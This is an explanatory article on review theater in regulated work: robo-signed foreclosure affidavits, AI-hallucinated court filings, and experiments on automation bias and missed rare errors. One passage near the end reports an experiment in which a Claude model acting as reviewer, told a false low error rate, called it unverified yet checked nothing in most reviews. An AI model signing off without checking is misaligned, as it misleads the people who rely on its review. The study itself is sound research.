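# AI-generated assurance documents and review theater in regulated work

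## What does a sign-off certify, and how can it be empty?

An assurance artifact is a document meant to give others grounds to believe that something was checked or is safe. Examples include audit reports, signed clinical notes, inspection certificates and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most assurance artifacts carry an attestation, a formal statement by a named person or firm that something is true or was done, usually with legal consequences if it is false. A sign-off is the signature or click by which a person approves the document and takes responsibility for it.

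Regulated work relies on signed documents because the people who use them cannot repeat the check. A judge has no access to a bank's payment records, and a nurse on the night shift did not attend the morning's examination. Both have to trust whoever signed the document. This saves labor because many people can act on one qualified person's check, but it also makes them depend entirely on a check they never see. Review theater is a review that leaves the usual traces (signature, date, checklist) but has little or no chance of finding an error.

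Producing a convincing document used to take some effort, which was at least weak evidence that somebody had engaged with the subject. Language models have removed most of that evidence, because they can draft a legal brief, a discharge summary or an audit report in seconds, in the right format and tone, whether or not the facts behind it exist. Readers then have to rely more on the signature. But empty signatures are much older than AI, and one of the largest known cases, in American mortgage lending, involved no AI.

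### What a signature can mean

A signature looks the same whether the signer means that she wrote the document, read it, checked it against the sources, judges its conclusion correct, or accepts liability if it turns out wrong. One of these claims can be true without the others. A law firm partner can accept liability for a brief she has only skimmed, and a proofreader can read every word of a toxicology report without any view on whether the dose is safe. Reading ten pages takes minutes, but checking them against the underlying records may take a day, and judging the conclusion may also require years of training.

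US food and drug regulation addresses this ambiguity in a section titled *Signature manifestations* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". Stating the meaning can still leave unclear what the signer checked. In *Signatures*, a question-and-answer column in the trade magazine BioPharm International, a company reported that an auditor had objected to its documents because up to ten reviewers signed them and nobody had defined what each was supposed to review. The company did not know how to be more precise. When all ten sign for "review", each can assume that someone else checked the figures.

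Organizations now use the phrase "human review" to describe how they control AI risk, and it has the same defect. Karl Hopkins, whose background is in British policing and operational risk, writes in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that if a colleague told him a supervisor had checked something, he would want to know what failure the supervisor was meant to spot, what information she had, and what happened to the document after she approved it.

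### How a sign-off comes to be empty

Sometimes someone has invented the evidence. Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a case in which AI-generated court transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody found the problem by rereading the same document more closely. A reviewer who checked only the file would have seen what looked like a complete and properly certified transcript.

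In other cases nobody reads the document. A Bank of America manager who signed 46,936 foreclosure documents in two years testified that "the process was just to sign the document", according to *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development.

Reading a document is not enough if the signer never compares it with its sources. In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), a Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal to help draft a brief. By his own account, he read the draft, finalized it and filed it. It contained non-existent authorities and made-up quotations, which a later Florida opinion described as AI hallucinations. He needed to look the cases up, because an invented case can read just like a real one and even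 attentive reading would not reliably have exposed the errors.

A reviewer can also check a document and then release the wrong version. A lawyer gave this explanation in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), decided by Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal. He wrote that he normally had AI software research and draft a filing, then verified every citation himself. He said he had removed the fake citations this time too, but worked from the wrong file while making final edits and submitted the AI's first draft. The court held that this did not excuse him and referred him to the Florida Bar. It also read the version he had meant to file, which omitted the controlling law, settled since at least 1979, under which the court had no jurisdiction to hear the petition. So even if he reviewed the draft as he described, he missed the jurisdiction problem that made the whole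 filing fail.

A sign-off can also be empty because the signer does not know enough to judge. Jeffrey Stephan led a document team of 15 at GMAC Mortgage, a large American lender, and signed affidavits about what borrowers owed. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, he testified that his training for the role had lasted three days, with no written materials, and that he reviewed each affidavit against the company's computer system. But he did not know how payment data got into that system or how GMAC made sure they were accurate, and he had no training in the court procedure for which he was signing. He was aware that a judge would rely on the affidavits. Stephan had almost no grounds for trusting the system's data, so checking affidavits against them gave little assurance that the affidavits were correct.

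A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another. An instruction to read more carefully would not have exposed the forged transcript, and software that ties an approval to one version of a file would not have improved Stephan's knowledge of payment records.

### What a signature is worth

The value of a signature to the person relying on it can be quantified. Suppose an office produces 1,000 drafts, of which 100 (10%) are defective. A reviewer reads them all, signs 882 of the 900 sound drafts (98%), and sends the other 18 back by mistake. The value of her signature then depends on how many of the 100 defective drafts she also signs.

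If she signs 40% of the defective drafts, her detection rate (the share of defective documents that a reviewer catches) is 60%. She signs 40 defective documents and 882 good ones, so 40 of the 922 signed documents, or 4.3%, are defective. If she instead signs 95% of the defective drafts, 95 of the 977 signed documents are defective, or 9.7%.

| Reviewer | Defective drafts signed | Sound drafts signed | Share of signed documents that are defective |
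|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of defects | 40 | 882 | 4.3% |
| Catches 5% of defects | 95 | 882 | 9.7% |
| Signs everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If *d* is the share of drafts that are defective, *m* the share of defective drafts that the reviewer signs, and *s* the share of sound drafts that she signs, then the chance that a signed document is defective is *dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)*s*). When *m* equals *s*, that chance is *d*, however many drafts the reviewer rejects. A signature therefore carries information only to the extent that it depends on what the document contains. If 10% of drafts are defective, for example, a reviewer who returns half of all drafts at random looks strict, but the chance that a signed document is defective is still 10%.

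To bring the risk in signed documents down to about 1%, the reviewer in this example would have to catch about 91 of the 100 defects. The risk also depends on the quality of the drafts. If 20% of them are defective instead of 10%, and she still catches 60% of the defects, 9.3% of the documents she signs are defective. That is about the same risk as when 10% of drafts were defective and the reviewer caught almost nothing. Changing how drafts are produced, for instance by handing the job to an AI system, therefore changes how reliable signed documents are, for better or worse, even if the reviewing stays the same.

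### Robo-signing in the United States

When an American homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the servicer, the company that collects the payments, can move to take the house. The HUD inspector general counted 23 states and jurisdictions where the servicer had to go through a court. The servicer filed a complaint and usually backed it with an affidavit, a written statement sworn before a notary. An employee typically swore, claiming personal knowledge, that the bank owned or held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. Judges routinely decided such cases by summary judgment, using the documents and without a trial, so the affidavit took the place of a witness's testimony.

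In the summer of 2010, lawyers for homeowners contesting foreclosures questioned some of the signers under oath, including employees and agents of GMAC, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. That report describes robo-signing as a few people signing a very large number of affidavits and other legal documents. The HUD inspector general defined it as signing automatically without a review or any verification of the facts. The second definition is better because volume is only a clue, though a strong one, that nobody reviewed the documents. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that Stephan testified to signing 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, possibly 10,000, and that neither he nor his team verified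 the information in the affidavits. The ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, calculated that 10,000 a month left him 1.5 minutes for each, but a 40-hour week would leave only about one minute.

The most detailed evidence comes from Bank of America, whose shipping logs, analyzed by the HUD Office of Inspector General, showed 809,000 signed foreclosure documents between October 2008 and September 2010. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. Monthly volume rose from 4,000 in November 2009 to more than 64,000 in April 2010. The true totals may be higher because the bank provided incomplete data. One former employee described signing stacks 12 to 18 inches high without reviewing the documents. Others admitted signing during unrelated meetings. Staff who processed affidavits were expected to complete 49 an hour, or one every 73 seconds, and one notary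 had a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour.

Everyone in the signing chain could believe that someone else did the real check. Quality control employees testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. A vice president in the signing department said that her staff checked only formatting and spelling. Many signers said they relied on a system to get the numbers right, but none could effectively describe it. One manager signed because a vice president had told her that somebody had already verified the information and that she only had to find the sticky note marking the place for her name. Staff in India were supposed to verify the judgment figures, but employees could not explain to government lawyers how the verification worked.

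The documents were wrong less often than this might suggest, at least on whether foreclosure was justified. US banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011) confirmed that signers often had neither checked the documents nor known the facts they swore to. But the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their loans, and the right party had generally brought the action. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, summarized the regulators' findings as pervasive document problems without widespread instances of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. At Bank of America, the HUD inspector general recalculated seven affidavits and found interest errors of $16 to $470, but the unpaid principal matched the insurance claim in all seven.

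An empty signature is different from a false document. The share of defective drafts was probably low before anyone signed them, and signing them did not lower it. But the regulators found some foreclosures that should have stopped because the borrower was on military service and protected by federal law, had just filed for bankruptcy, or was keeping up payments under a trial loan modification. A real review is meant to catch these exceptions. The regulators also warned that their sample was small, that they had not analyzed full payment histories, and that they could not reliably estimate how many foreclosures were wrong.

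The regulators ordered servicers to hire consultants to go back through the files for errors and harm to borrowers. In 2013 they ended these reviews for all but one servicer and replaced them with $3.9 billion in cash payments to about 4.4 million borrowers, plus $6 billion in foreclosure prevention, as GAO later reported. By then the consultants had charged nearly $2 billion, according to HuffPost's *GAO Foreclosure Report Finds Bank Regulators Failed To Provide 'Key Oversight'*, or roughly $20,000 per loan, according to two members of Congress. The episode illustrates why readers depend on the first signature, since repeating the check afterwards cost so much that even the government gave up on it.

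The main legal response came in February 2012, when the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion agreement with the five largest servicers. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) lists $20 billion in relief for borrowers and $5 billion in cash for the federal and state governments, with part of the cash going to people who had lost their homes. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Term Sheet* (2012) required signers to base affidavits on their own review and personal knowledge. If one person did not know all the facts, a second had to sign a separate affidavit for the rest. Servicers had to employ enough people and give them "reasonable time to prepare, verify, and execute" the documents. They could no longer pay volume incentives that encouraged haste, or use signature stamps except for permitted electronic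 filings. Most of these terms concern the conditions under which people sign, which is sensible because every Bank of America affidavit already contained the right words.

### Checking as a ritual

The settlement also added another layer of checking to the one that had failed. Each servicer set up an internal review group independent of its servicing operations, and a court-appointed monitor used tests against set metrics to report on compliance. The monitor's *Citi Filing oversight update* (2013) describes this structure for Citi. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, or $5 million for certain repeat violations.

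This reflex, to answer a failed check with another check, is a central theme of *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Power starts from the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, when it spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other fields. He traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors cannot watch all the work directly, so they inspect the organization's control systems and the records those systems produce, and the organization learns to produce records that an auditor can inspect. Over time the records can reflect the work less and less, while the audit still reassures outsiders without telling them much about what happens inside. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to this kind of auditing. Because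 it is rarely clear what a good audit would have found, a scandal tends to lead to demands for more auditing and seldom to doubts about auditing itself.

Bank of America's quality control staff fit this description closely. It is easy to record and audit whether a stamp is straight, but that has no bearing on whether a family owes the money. The pattern also occurs outside banking. In Britain, the 2009 Nimrod Review into the loss of a military aircraft criticized a safety case that had become a paperwork exercise.

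Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, called their review of Power's book "critical but constructive". The foreclosure scandal also provides a serious argument for formal checks. The courts required a named person to swear to the facts, so a homeowner's lawyer could ask that person under oath whether they had checked them, and the answer could embarrass the bank. Investigators could count documents by signer and pursue the false claims of personal knowledge as violations. If the banks had been allowed to submit unsigned printouts, the same judges would have received the same unverified figures, but lawyers and investigators would have had no signer to question.

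That is a good argument, and it shows that a formality can be worth keeping even when it catches no errors. But most readers want more from a signature, because this benefit comes only after the harm, and only if somebody investigates. Stephan estimated that he had been a signing officer for two years when the lawyer questioned him, which comes to 144,000 documents at 6,000 a month. Power complains that checks may not detect anything, and the foreclosure record supports him on that point.

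### Fraud, negligence and inattention

People who sign without checking commit different kinds of wrong, and some do nothing wrong. Fraud requires someone to know that a statement is false and intend others to rely on it. For example, employees of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for servicers, forged the signatures of authorized signers and had the documents notarized as genuine, at the direction of chief executive Lorraine Brown and others. Temporary workers, hired because they were cheap, signed thousands of documents a day. Over six years the scheme put more than a million such documents into public property records, and a court sentenced Brown to five years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*. Similarly, regulators in 2024 accused the audit firm BF Borgers of faking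 audit work.

Negligence does not require intent, only that the signer failed to take the care they had a duty to take. What counts as care depends on what a competent person ought to know, and for AI drafts that has changed fast. A lawyer who filed invented cases in early 2023 could say with some plausibility that he did not know software would make them up. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida court rejected that excuse and quoted a federal appeals court on whether ignorance of the risk was still a defense: "it is certainly no longer so."

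The robo-signers are harder to classify. One of the Bank of America managers acknowledged that she had no personal knowledge when she signed, so her sworn claim to have it was false, and she was in a position to know that. But she and her colleagues may well have believed the figures, because their superiors had told them that others had verified them. They misrepresented their own checking and took too little care over whether the debt figures were correct. A signer who clicks "reviewed" on an AI draft that she trusts but has not examined is in much the same position.

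A reviewer can have the sources, training and time, intend to check, and still miss an error. This honest failure of attention involves no deceit and may not breach any duty. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one reason this happens to conscientious people. The law rightly treats such a reviewer differently from Lorraine Brown, and the threat of prison will do little to improve her detection rate. But her good faith does not protect the person relying on the document. If she passes 95 of every 100 defective drafts, the risk in what she signs is 9.7%, whether or not she tried to catch the errors.

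## Why do qualified reviewers pass errors in AI drafts?

Most people who review AI drafts know their subject and mean to do the job properly, but they still miss errors for three main reasons. AI produces drafts faster than anyone can check them, every draft looks finished, and people search less carefully once a machine has given them an answer. Better AI may add to the problem, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

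### More drafts than anyone can check

Suppose a proper check of one document takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the underlying records and compare them with the draft. In a seven-hour day she can check 35 documents. When people wrote the documents, the time it took them limited how many reached her. Now she receives 200 AI-generated drafts a day. Checking them all properly would take 40 hours, or nearly six reviewers. If she is the only reviewer, she has about two minutes for each.

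To estimate what she misses, we need to relate checking time to detection. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how much time AI really saves, uses a formula from the mathematics of search. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a defect. If *κ* is five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, a 12-minute check catches 91% of defects and a 2.1-minute check catches 34%. If 10% of drafts are defective and she signs all the sound ones, 1.0% of the documents she signs after 12-minute checks are defective, compared with 6.8% after 2.1-minute checks.

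She could instead check 35 drafts properly and leave the other 165 unsigned. By the formula, skimming all 200 catches about seven of the day's 20 defects, while fully checking 35 drafts picked at random catches about three. Skimming comes out ahead because the formula counts the first minute of a check as being as productive as any other. If she needs two minutes to open the records and find the right page, skimming catches almost nothing and the full checks still catch about three. This seems closer to most regulated work, where checking means going back to a source. Leaving the 165 drafts unsigned also lets everybody see that nobody has checked them.

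AI can draft work much faster than experts can review it. Lijo quotes figures from the paper on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. GPT-5 produced an attempt in about 4.5 minutes, so it could write about 24 in the time an expert takes to review one. Even if drafts were instant, the work could go at most 3.7 times faster unless experts spent less time on review. In medicine, *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care physicians typically handle about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half a day. That is 36 seconds per message, which leaves little time to check a reply, whoever writes it. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) describes the same bottleneck in software engineering, but on thin evidence, since seven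 of its eight sources are blogs, LinkedIn posts and similar pieces.

Employers may also reward the wrong reviewer. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who looks only at time will prefer the second analyst, at least until a client finds the errors. Bank of America's target of 49 affidavits an hour created the same incentive to skip checks, without any AI.

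### A tidy draft no longer means that someone took trouble

A reviewer who cannot check everything looks for signs of trouble. Careless human writers often leave signs like a missing date, a paragraph pasted from another file, or a total that does not match the column above it. These signs are imperfect, but they help the reviewer decide where to spend her time.

Suppose people write 1,000 documents, of which 200 look sloppy, and 30% of the sloppy ones are defective, compared with 5% of the 800 tidy ones. A reviewer who checks only the sloppy ones reads a fifth of the documents but sees 60 of the 100 defective ones. Now suppose AI writes the 1,000 documents, and 100 are again defective, but all of them look tidy. If she picks 200 by appearance, she will see about 20 defective ones, a third as many as before.

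It is unclear how much reviewers ever relied on such signs. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research, writes of a "fluency trap", and *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites warnings that fluent output may lead people, especially less experienced learners, to accept it too early. But those warnings come from viewpoint and survey papers. Nobody seems to have tested the effect directly on professional documents by giving reviewers the same errors in polished and in clumsy prose and comparing how many they catch.

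Appearance is even less help when the draft leaves something out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can look up the cases a brief cites but has to redo the research to find a controlling case it omits. Even so, the little evidence on human reviewers doesn't show them catching far fewer omissions than false statements. As *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes, physicians in an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients caught missing content about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. But that experiment had only four faulty drafts, and a physician already knows what a reply about a possible blood clot should contain, whereas a lawyer may never have heard of the missing case.

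### Automation bias

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, where crews came to depend on automated guidance that was sometimes wrong. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described two kinds of mistake it causes. A pilot makes a commission error when he follows wrong automated advice, such as by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. He makes an omission error when he misses a problem because the system didn't alert him to it, such as an engine fire that set off no warning. A physician reviewing an AI draft can likewise approve a wrong dose or overlook a dangerous drug interaction that the draft never mentions.

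*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes a passage in which Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave an explanation based on attention. People have several demands on their limited attention, so they withdraw it from whatever the machine seems to be handling. This usually causes no problems because the machine is usually right, so the habit grows.

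A reviewer whose attention is withdrawn can fail to open the source, or can open it without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people called up all the information they needed to catch the machine's mistake but still followed the machine. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence that attention matters. When AI failed to mark a cancer on a mammogram, radiologists looked at the cancer less often and for less time, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

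### What the experiments found

Of these experiments on automation bias, the one by Lyell and colleagues is the most informative because it also measured how people did without automated checks. The researchers asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for them. The system checked nothing in three cases, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in another three, and flagged a safe one instead in the remaining three. The researchers warned the students that alerts had occasionally been wrong and told them always to check the built-in drug reference.

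| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Wrong alerts did a lot of harm to the students' decisions, but the students were poor at finding errors alone, and correct alerts helped them enormously. If they behaved the same way however reliable the system was, alerts would reduce the number of dangerous prescriptions as long as the system was right in more than about 41% of cases. It would have to be right in about 96% to reduce the number of safe medicines withheld. A system with accuracy between those two figures could therefore prevent one kind of error and cause more of the other. Interruptions and longer patient histories had no clear effect on automation bias, although the researchers had expected a heavier mental load to make it worse.

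Experience gives reviewers only limited protection against AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

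| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. These figures do not include accuracy without any suggestion, so differences between the images could explain part of the gap between accuracy with correct suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones. However, a gap of 37 to 60 points is hard to explain that way.

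Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who had error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three affected cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT,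 according to NEJM Clinician. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so lack of time seems an unlikely explanation.

The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given advice that was wrong half of the time did worse than they would have done alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues included such a group in an experiment with management consultants, which used real GPT-4 output instead of planted errors. They picked a business task that looked ordinary but that the model handled badly. Lijo reports that consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 got it right 70.6% of the time in 30.9 minutes, and those who also received an overview of how to prompt the model got it right 60.0% of the time in 26.2 minutes. Lijo cautions that the consultants may have trusted the model too much, but that they also had good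 reason to check less because little was at stake for them in an experiment.

Biro and colleagues (2025) came closest to studying the review of AI-written documents. They gave 20 practicing primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors: a typo in the name of a medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. In the survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

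Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of physicians in the study sent the faulty drafts unedited, and at least 65% missed each error. So at least 20% of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the parts of a draft that matter.

Four of the 18 drafts were faulty (22%). If the physicians sent all the sound drafts, about 16% of the messages they sent were still faulty. That would be a reduction, but patients probably wouldn't consider these messages properly checked. The experiment does not show how much of the failure was due to automation bias, because nobody measured how often the same physicians make these mistakes when they write replies themselves.

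### Rare errors are easier to miss

Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians may also have missed errors because most of the drafts were fine, which dulled their vigilance. Research on visual search gives that idea some support. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target in a series of displays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

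The usual explanation for missed rare targets is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, in many of these misses the searcher never inspected the target before answering that there was none. Another explanation is that people who have answered "absent" many times in a row do so again out of habit, before they can stop themselves. People also seem to change how much evidence they want before they report a problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling images missed fewer targets as targets became more common, but they also raised more false alarms.

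The effect also occurs outside laboratories. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. North American screening finds cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that airport baggage screeners also look for things that turn up in well under 1% of cases. Other researchers have found the effect in those screeners and in drivers watching for road hazards,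 and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because they tend to miss the same rare items. In the labeling experiment, pooling several people's judgments usually reduced errors. But in one of the studies, when only 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the pooled answer was worse than a single person's. When each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote makes a miss even more likely.

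All of this research concerns images. The effect could be weaker or stronger for a reviewer of discharge summaries, who reads sentences, compares them with records and uses medical knowledge. The explanation that people give up sooner still seems to apply, though, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 99 summaries has good reason to go faster on the next.

### Does better AI still reduce the total harm?

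When drafts contain fewer errors, reviewers can catch a smaller share of them without letting more through. If Wolfe's figures applied to batches of 1,000 drafts, the results would be as follows.

| Drafts with an error | Errors before review | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

With each successive row, the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors, but fewer errors reach the reader. From the second row to the third, errors become ten times rarer, while the share she misses less than doubles.

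The harm from less careful review is also limited. If 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 16% of those errors, 1.6% of documents reach the reader with an error. An AI system that makes errors in fewer than 1.6% of its drafts does better than that even with no review. If its error rate is between 1.6% and 10%, the result depends on how quickly reviewers become less careful as errors become rarer.

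In Lijo's model, when AI makes fewer errors, a sensible reviewer reduces checking by just enough to cancel the improvement. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if the chance of finding a defect in that minute, multiplied by the time that finding it saves later, exceeds one minute. If a defect takes ten minutes to fix now and 600 minutes to deal with after it gets through, and *κ* is again five minutes, the reviewer should stop once the chance that a defect remains has fallen to 5/590, or about 0.85%. She needs about 12 minutes to get there when the error rate is 10%, and less than one minute when it is 1%. In both cases about 0.85% of documents go out with a defect, so better AI makes the work faster but no safer. Safety improves only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

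All this assumes she knows the error rate. If she believes it is 1% when it is really 10%, she checks for under a minute and lets about 8.5% of documents through with a defect, ten times as many as if she knew the true rate. A better system can therefore do more harm than a worse one. Suppose a new system halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but she is so impressed that she estimates the rate at 0.5% and stops checking. The share of documents that pass with a defect then rises from 0.85% to 5%.

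Lijo tested this part of the model in October 2026, using AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewer, a Claude model, could look up any of nine figures in an AI-drafted financial brief, and 30% of the briefs contained one wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Instructing it to treat the claimed track record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error every time it looked up the relevant line, so "looking but not seeing" did not cause its misses. Lijo stresses that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it shows that false confidence alone can leave a review with little or no checking.

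The number of documents matters too. At 35 drafts a day, with a 10% error rate and 12-minute checks, about one defective document gets through every three days. At 200 drafts a day, with a 1% error rate and two-minute checks, about four get through every three days, even though each document is somewhat safer. If the extra documents replace worse ones that people used to write, total harm may still fall. If they are new documents, produced only because they are now cheap to produce, total harm rises. Error counts also don't measure severity, and the mistakes that remain in a very good system may be the hardest for a person to see.

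### How far to trust these experiments

The studies are small. Dratsch had 27 radiologists, Qazi 44 physicians and Biro 20, and four faulty drafts are too few to show which kinds of error physicians miss most. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the harm, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that the effect exists, because wrong advice made people do worse in prescribing, mammography and written diagnosis, and Lyell's comparison with unaided work rules out the simplest alternative explanations.

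Errors in these experiments were also much more common than serious errors should be in practice. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's later images and in half of the cases for Qazi's second group. Some real systems may make errors nearly as often if minor ones are counted. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those using AI to write notes reported errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, though about half of users called the errors insignificant or minor. If the low-prevalence effect holds for documents, reviewers in practice will miss a larger share of the rare, serious errors than these experiments suggest.

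On the other hand, the experiments may overstate how often reviewers miss errors, because participants in a simulation cannot hurt a patient and may take less care than they would at work. But real consequences do not reliably prevent reviewers from missing errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

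Some studies find that people rely too little on automated advice. According to Sánchez, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), while those without it scored 74% and the model alone scored 92%. So the physicians made little use of advice that was better than their own judgment. An article in Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that this is strongest among highly trained experts. Lyell's students also overrode some correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine.

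Experience may protect people more on some tasks than on others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the relevant scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence against Dratsch's finding that experts are vulnerable too.

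Evidence from routine care is more reassuring than the simulations. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 screened and cut the reading workload by 44%. Some of those radiologists may well have followed wrong advice, but the system's help outweighed any such harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that specialists' notes simply adopted the chatbot's content. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

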